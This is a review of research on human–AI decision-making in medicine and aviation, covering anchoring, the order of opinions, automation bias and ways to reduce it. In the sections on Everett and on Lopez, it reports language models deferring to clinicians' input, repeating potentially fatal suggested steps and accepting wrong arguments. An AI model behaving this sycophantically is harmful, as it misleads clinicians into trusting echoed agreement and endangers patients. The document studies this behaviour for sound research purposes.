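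The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each expert's final answer depended on the AI and how much on the expert's own earlier answer.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

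The AI made the experts more accurate overall, and they relied on it more when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring. But the countdown also made the experts' own estimates worse, which is a good reason to rely more on the AI. By the formula above, errors that grow from 13.6 to 15.3 points should raise the ratio of the two weights from 0.72 to about 0.92. The ratio rose to 0.96, so most of the shift could be sensible. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the experts'.

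The experiment probably also overstates how much the AI influenced people. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely gives the same number, even without advice. If the first estimate was unusually low, the second will tend to be higher, which can look like movement toward the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how large this effect is.

Still, some of the influence was harmful. Genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to be reliable, so the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who was right at first followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The rate of harmful changes was the same with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4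 to 27.8 points with the countdown.

### Radiologists who gave a provisional answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the effect of this order. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the predictions and could revise their answer.

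| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The differences are small, but they fit the idea that an early prediction pulls people toward it whether or not it is right. Better evidence comes from the red triangle that the AI put next to any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below this cutoff should look much alike on the X-ray, so a jump at the cutoff in how often radiologists report them must come mostly from the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points when the AI came first and 11 points when it came second (p < 0.01). This comparison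 avoids the problem with the weight of advice because it doesn't require an initial judgment.

Showing the AI's flags first had little effect on how often radiologists reported findings that needed immediate care. They reported 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the AI first and 65% when they saw it second, compared with 76% and 65% for less serious findings. Perhaps they looked more carefully when an error could kill the animal.

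Overall accuracy is weak evidence of which order is better. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have been right about 93% of the time. The answers counted as correct were also majority votes among other radiologists, who often disagreed.

Radiologists who had already committed to an answer rarely changed it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They may have anchored on their own answers, or they may not have wanted to reopen a finished case. A provisional answer protected them from the AI's errors partly by making them ignore the AI. Answering first didn't add time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

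### A trial with AI before or after the clinician

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders, with either the clinician or a language model giving an opinion first. Seventy US clinicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers instructed to act as a colleague. It gave five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, compared its opinion with the clinician's, noted where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

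Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first worked alone with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise. Physicians who did not know where the answers came from scored them on a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

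| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders clearly beat conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. That is about a third of a point on a four-point scale. The result is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the statistical test treated every case as independent even though each clinician completed about four. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five people to the same order, so a few sessions with strong clinicians could have affected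 the result.

When the AI gave its opinion second, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%), 11 of them by only one point. The 75% baseline comes from the same clinicians' answers before they saw the AI's opinion, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the case.

The article gives the score for the AI working alone as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably the rounded median and the 87% the mean. The clinicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. Neither group of clinicians did better than the AI alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

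If an AI scores 87% and clinicians score 75%, any arrangement that makes clinicians follow the AI more will probably raise their scores. The trial's order effect therefore can't show whether seeing the AI first would also help in cases where the AI does worse than the clinician.

### The AI anchors on the clinician

Everett and colleagues' other main finding concerns whether the AI followed its instructions to analyze the case independently before considering what the clinician had written. The researchers compared its diagnoses with the clinicians' in 58 cases, half from each group.

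| | AI had not seen the clinician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI's list included all of the clinician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

For diagnoses, the difference was 1 in 29 versus 14 in 29, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the sample covered only two of the six patient cases, and the researchers chose this analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts.

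The instruction probably failed because telling a language model to ignore some of its input doesn't remove that input. The second opinion the clinicians received was therefore partly their own. An AI that lists five diagnoses and repeats all three of the clinician's can add at most two. This could also explain some of the advantage of having the AI go first, since it then had more room to list diseases the clinician had not thought of.

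A clinician can't easily see this happening. The clinician could have suspected flattery if the AI had said "I agree with you", but here the same diagnoses appeared under a heading that presented them as independent analysis. Such agreement is weak evidence that either the clinician or the AI is right, yet nearly all the clinicians said seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

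Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how much a clinician's input changes an AI's recommendations in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. The study shares several researchers with the trial and uses the same instruction to analyze each case independently. It tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for 21 versions in all, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version received every case in three forms: by itself, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading list. The misleading list omitted the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might choose.

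The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average with the expert's list. Much of this gain may come from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. They included it 5.4 points less often with the misleading list. GPT-4o dropped the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 dropped by 10.4 points without step-by-step reasoning and by less than 5 points with higher levels of reasoning. GPT-4o belongs to the same family as the model in Everett and colleagues' trial, so the 48% overlap is probably higher than it would be with a newer model.

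Reading the misleading list, which omitted the correct diagnosis, led some models to omit it too, even though the list did not argue against it or for any particular disease. In a team, this means that when a clinician overlooks a diagnosis, sharing their list can cause the AI that was supposed to catch the error to repeat it.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Physicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. These figures overstate the risk in a single conversation, because a step counted as repeated even if it appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

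When the clinician's input began with a statement of low confidence in the reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to the misleading list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than it had alone. All three still benefited from the expert's list. Clinicians who share their opinion with an AI should therefore say how sure they are, though the statement of low confidence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

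### Arguing with the AI afterwards

Some teams may hope to settle a disagreement with the AI by discussing it, an approach Lopez and colleagues also tested. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model had picked a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had been right.

| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
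| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o gave in to almost any argument, so its agreement was very weak evidence that the argument was right. With more reasoning, GPT-5 resisted bad arguments much better but also rejected most of the good ones. Whether an argument persuades an AI is therefore better evidence about the model than about the patient. A test result or fact that the AI has not seen would be more informative.

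The models in this study date from late 2025 or earlier, and the clinicians' arguments were short and polished. Newer models may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, but Lopez and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that more reasoning alone will make them better at it.

### Serial and concurrent use

People can decide first and then review the AI's answer, which researchers call serial use, or have the AI's answer while they work, which is called concurrent use. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* compared the two on 82 cases of rare hormonal disease. The AI, called PULSE, combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. It ranked the correct disease first in 57.3% of cases. Without help, junior specialists did so in 34.6% and residents in 23.4%.

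| | Correct first diagnosis | Correlation with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, five junior specialists | 47.6% to 56.1% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Concurrent, three junior specialists | 45.1% to 59.8% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Concurrent, three residents | 48.8% to 62.2% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Accuracy was similar in all three groups, but the physicians who had committed first ended up closer to the AI. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite. Because there were so few physicians, and different ones in each group, the contrast may come from the individuals rather than the order.

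The difference between the tasks may also explain it. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists were reading ordinary X-rays, as they do every day, and had little reason to doubt themselves. The junior specialists were diagnosing diseases they had rarely or never seen, so they probably knew that their first answers were often wrong. In 35% to 47% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one after seeing the AI's answer. People may change a first answer more readily if they gave it with little confidence.

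The residents' results suggest that early help can benefit people who don't know enough to form a useful first opinion. But relying on the AI from the start could also keep residents from learning to diagnose these diseases themselves, an effect the study did not measure.

### Whether people should commit before they consult

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the clearest support for committing first. It reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the clinical information, and least accurate without AI. Physicians who received the advice later examined the clinical information more thoroughly, thought more about the AI's reasons, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also benefited more from good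 advice that contradicted them.

That last result differs from Fogliato and colleagues' finding that radiologists mostly ignored contradictory advice. One possible reason is that the physicians saw the AI's reasoning and could look for the step where it differed from their own. The radiologists got only a flag and a confidence score.

Seeing the AI's prediction early can also make people neglect facts that the AI doesn't have. In the working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists evaluated chest X-rays with different combinations of AI predictions and the patient's history, which the AI had not seen. Without AI predictions, the history improved the radiologists' judgments most in the cases where it mattered most. With AI predictions, this relationship reversed. The radiologists worked just as hard but paid less attention to the history, and their answers stayed closer to the AI's.

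Some of this loss is reasonable, since the history adds less once the AI has made the image easier to interpret. But the loss was about 2.6 times as large as that would justify. The radiologist is the only team member who knows the history, and the AI's answer makes the radiologist less likely to use that history, so the team fails to use unshared information. The comparison was between having and not having the AI's prediction, so it doesn't establish that the radiologist could prevent the loss by committing to an opinion before seeing the prediction.

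Other experiments support giving advice early. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people watched videos of game show contestants and predicted who would cooperate. They relied significantly more on an algorithm's warnings when the warnings came before the video than when they came after it. This greater reliance was sensible because the algorithm was much better at the task than they were.

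*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper on teams, also found that teams made better predictions when they got an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But these teams put less effort into working out together how the parts of the problem were related. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their decisions worse.

Sometimes it makes little difference whether the human or the AI gives an opinion first. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists, some of whom saw AI predictions only after reading the same cases unaided. It found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. The AI predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists but did not improve the radiologists' average performance, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists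 also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray.

Much of the conflict between these results probably comes from differences in how good the AI was compared with the people. If the AI is much better, showing its opinion first helps because people follow it more. If it is unreliable, or people know something important that it doesn't, they need to form their own view first. A team often can't tell which situation it is in, since an AI that is better on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. When the decision has serious consequences, it is then safer for people to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's, provided they are willing to reconsider.

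People's preferences are a poor guide to whether they should see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts improved most when they used the AI as a final quality check, but many preferred having it from the start because it made the work faster and increased their confidence.

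### Keeping both opinions independent

The rule "commit first, then consult" doesn't specify what the AI should see. Writing down a diagnosis first protects clinicians' own judgment, but if they then paste it into the chat, they bias the AI's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's opinion before sharing one's own, at least with models that agree easily.

The two recommendations are compatible. A clinician can write down a diagnosis and their confidence in it, give the AI only the facts of the case in a new conversation, and then compare the answers. Everett and colleagues intended something similar, but their system received the clinician's answers in the same message as the case. In a team, each person could write down an opinion before seeing anyone else's.

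Gurkan and Yan's results suggest that the AI should share the facts themselves before the person commits to an opinion. Otherwise, the person may commit too soon, without a fact that the AI could have supplied.

The AI's opinion can still fail to be independent if the person describing the case has already committed to a diagnosis. A clinician who already believes in tamponade might play down whatever doesn't fit, as the simulated patients did in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, and leave the silent lung out of the summary. Everett and colleagues' participants couldn't make this mistake, because they all pasted in the same complete case. In a hospital, it would be safer to record the findings before anyone names a diagnosis, or to let the AI read the patient's record directly.

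When two independent opinions differ, the person who gave one of them may not be the best choice to decide between them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of resolving such disagreements, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten earlier datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, a person received the AI's advice and made the final choice. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and a second person who had seen neither answer settled any disagreement.

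| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person advised by the AI | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. By these figures, the independent second person settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for the advised person. Across all cases, the method with a second person was 4.45 percentage points more accurate.

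The comparison somewhat favors the second person, because an extra human opinion could also have helped those who received advice. Berger and colleagues also calculated the results by combining existing answers, so no team in their study worked this way. When the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with it about half the time, probably because people and machines both make mistakes on difficult cases.

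The method required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which may be too expensive for routine decisions. The method works best when the second person is skilled, so a hospital could have junior physicians make the first judgment and ask a senior colleague only when they disagree with the AI. The senior colleague should see the findings before hearing which diagnosis came from whom.

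## Automation bias and the checks meant to reduce it

People who form their own opinion first can still drop it too readily when a machine's advice contradicts it, or stop looking for problems when the machine gives no warning. Psychologists studied both errors in flight simulators in the 1990s.

### Errors of commission and omission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by following an automated aid's recommendation even though training or other reliable evidence contradicts it, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. In the chest injury case, a team would make an error of commission if it drained the sac around the heart because a computer suggested tamponade, despite the silent lung. It would make an error of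 omission if it never listened to the lungs because no alarm had sounded.

In the experiment, eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centered on a screen while also watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The averages below come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA.

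| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, people with the aid did better than people without it. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true of the events the aid missed. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked properly and about six fewer where it failed. That shortfall may be overstated, because people without the aid apparently got full marks on the six events with wrong instructions, although they made mistakes on 18% of ordinary events.

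Experienced pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a study in which pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco got a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone would not be enough. In a similar experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they checked a recommendation.

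### When following the AI is justified

Following a wrong recommendation isn't always bias. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, a physician working alone is right in 75%, and the physician can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The physician's best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though one case in ten will go wrong and look careless in hindsight.

The students' errors count as bias because a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate would have exposed the aid's mistake. Clinicians rarely have anything so reliable to check. A fair test for bias is the one used for premature commitment, which is whether the person could have found evidence against the AI's answer and whether looking for it was worth the effort. The same test applies when an aid gives no warning. If an alarm nearly always sounds when something is wrong, its silence is evidence that nothing is wrong.

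The bias may also depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally under both labels.

### When an imperfect AI still helps

Whether an AI improves decisions depends on how often it is right and on what people do when it is wrong. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, r the person's accuracy in those cases, and w the person's accuracy when the AI is wrong. The person's overall accuracy with the AI is

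p·r + (1 − p)·w.

If u is the person's accuracy without the AI, and r is greater than w, the AI helps only if

p > (u − w) / (r − w).

Suppose, using invented values, that a person decides correctly 90% of the time when the AI is right (r = 0.90), 40% of the time when it is wrong (w = 0.40), and 75% of the time without it (u = 0.75). The AI then helps only if it is right more than 70% of the time.

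| AI alone (p) | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 75% | 85% |

With these values, the person and the AI together do better than either alone only if p is between 70% and 80%. Above 80%, the person still benefits from the AI but would do better to accept all its answers, because they lose more by overruling right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones.

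The formula also gives a standard for judging any check on automation bias. A check that makes people more skeptical raises w but may lower r. It improves accuracy only if

(increase in w) / (decrease in r) > p / (1 − p).

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the gain in w must be more than nine times the loss in r. If it is right half the time, any gain larger than the loss is enough. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong will therefore make skepticism look much more useful than it would be with a good AI.

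The calculation is simplified. People change how much they rely on an AI as they learn how good it is, so r and w don't stay fixed. The AI may also tend to fail on difficult cases, where the person would have scored below 75% even without the AI.

Hospitals often don't know p. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time had little chance of noticing how often the model was wrong.

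The value of u can also change. Sánchez cites a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their centers introduced AI, they found a growth in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before. A fall in u lowers the break-even point, so an AI could look more useful only because people had become worse without it. But the study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

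### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured r and w for 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

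| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others without rejecting more of the right ones. So they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, not just more skeptical. There were only five of them, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

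The study did not compare these results with readings done without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it can't show whether the suggestions did more harm than good. The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms, and the inexperienced readers averaged about 62% correct. The suggestions made them worse only if they would have scored above 62% alone. The study shows how easily wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but this probably happens less often in clinical use, where a system would be wrong much less than 30% of the time.

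A later study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, did include unaided reading and also measured omission. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers typically found 71% of those 14 cancers alone and 39% with the AI.

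The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly dismissed 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they read without it. The AI scored each mark from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. They may also have dropped suspicions about areas the AI had not marked, which would help on a normal image but do harm on one where the AI had missed a cancer.

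Eye tracking hints at how the omissions happened. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a small change compared with the 32-point drop in detection. Perhaps readers looked at much the same areas but assumed nothing was wrong because the AI had flagged nothing.

### Physicians who had trained with AI

Training people to question AI is an obvious way to reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of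 the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

Those averages include the three cases with sound recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the misled physicians scored only about 62% on the flawed ones, or 57% using the adjusted difference. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

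If the physicians in the trial average 85% when the AI is right and 62% when it is wrong, they would average about 83% with an AI that was wrong in one case out of ten. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they would have done better alone. It also had no untrained physicians, so the course may have helped, though not enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that, in aviation and similar fields, simple practice does not overcome complacency, which arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Clinicians who know that an AI can be wrong may likewise be too busy to check it.

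### Forcing people to think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, in an experiment with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the answer with an explanation from the start. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

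Deciding first may also lead people to reject good advice. When Fogliato and colleagues had radiologists give a provisional answer first, accuracy on clearer findings was four points higher when the AI was wrong and two points lower when the AI was right. If those small differences are real, deciding first would improve accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than a third of the time.

People can also miss more AI errors when rejecting an output takes more effort than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people review figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect.

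A hospital that asks clinicians for a written reason only when they overrule the AI could cause the same problem, because agreeing would be the quickest way to finish. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that incentive but take more time. Participants who were already skeptical of AI found more of the errors and were also more accurate overall, so catching wrong figures evidently helped them more than doubting correct ones hurt them.

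### Explanations

An explanation could help people catch errors if it gives them something to check. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians who judged cases involving three diagnoses. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The figures below combine results from McKnight's Senior Living and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
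|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations did not seem to make clinicians reject good advice, but they gave little protection against bad advice, since the improvement with the biased AI could easily be due to chance. The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard AI raised it.

Heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's answer, have a similar limitation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps to 94 student and qualified radiographers, followed by the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations. This feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. A heatmap can reveal that an AI based its answer on the wrong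 bone, but it will look sensible if the AI misjudged the right one.

Written reasoning may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology. Step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses, and by 7.2% compared with an answer that had no explanation. The advantage over the list suggests that showing alternatives does little unless the AI also gives reasons for choosing among them. These overall gains don't separate the effect of catching the AI's errors from the effect of accepting more of its correct answers.

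Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the AI has made its prediction, so they may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. A persuasive explanation could therefore raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. A clinician can more safely rely on a reason they can check against the patient, such as "breath sounds are equal on both sides", than on a general account of why the diagnosis is likely.

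### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to direct physicians' attention to the recommendations that most needed it. They used a design similar to that of their earlier trial with planted errors. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

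Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. The numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9; p = 0.016).

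That result is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also led physicians to reject good advice. Suppose the display raised scores by 20 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the average gain would be 7.5 points, very close to what the trial found. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the same display would lower scores by almost 4 points on average. A display that raised scores whether ChatGPT was right or wrong could have produced the same trial result, and it would be useful with any AI.

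The researchers call the display a behavioral nudge, but its ratings also gave physicians new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three more models. These ratings may be less useful outside the trial. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself, since models with similar training may make the same mistake. A green light on a shared mistake could make automation bias worse. Testing the display on natural errors would show how serious this problem is.

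### Making somebody responsible

People may also check less when they feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested four responsibility arrangements with 96 physicians in China. For each of ten written cases, physicians made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own answer if the two disagreed. Three of the groups first read a statement about how clinicians and AI developers shared responsibility, and a prompt repeated the message during each case.

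| Responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% |
| Entirely the physician's | 59.6% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The reminders at moments of disagreement, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (p = 0.004). Accuracy fell with equal responsibility, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Making physicians fully responsible had no visible effect, which is a concern for hospitals that rely on clinicians always having the final word.

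Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with GPT-5.2 more and revised their answers more than those in the other two groups, with no significant difference between the equal and dynamic groups. The reminders therefore did not work by making physicians more resistant to the AI, yet the group that received them ended up 22 points more accurate than the other of these two groups. Perhaps the reminders led physicians to revise incorrect answers and shared responsibility led them to revise correct ones, but Liu and Wu don't separate the results by whether the AI was right. The study had 24 physicians in each group and only ten cases, so the result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

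The reminders also couldn't catch an error that the physician and the AI shared, because the software went straight to the next case when their diagnoses matched.

Older research on pilots also found little benefit from imposing responsibility. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would help.

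### Whether groups resist better than individuals

A second person ought to catch some of what the first one misses. In the student flight experiment, people with the aid did not follow about 35% of its wrong instructions. If two such people checked independently and either could stop the action, they would avoid following about 58%.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews made commission and omission errors about as often as individuals did. Training that focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, possibly because people can question a wrong instruction but have nothing to question when the automation gives no alert.

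One likely reason is that each member checks less because someone else is there. People generally try less hard in a group than alone, and Aviation Today reports that the same may happen when their teammate is a computer. In a crew of two with an automated aid, each person may therefore leave the checking to the other or to the aid.

Discussing a decision as a group doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared individuals and groups who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, though they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Social validation could partly explain the greater reliance. When an AI agrees with one member of a divided group, that member gains support,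 and the others may take the agreement as confirmation that the member is right.

Relying more on the AI helps when the AI is good. But a team that adds people to catch the AI's errors should not expect them to do so through discussion alone.

### People who overrule a better AI

People can also make the opposite mistake to automation bias and ignore advice that would have helped them. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that the combination did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The gap between the combination and the better of the two was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results when people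 were better than the AI and worsened results when the AI was better.

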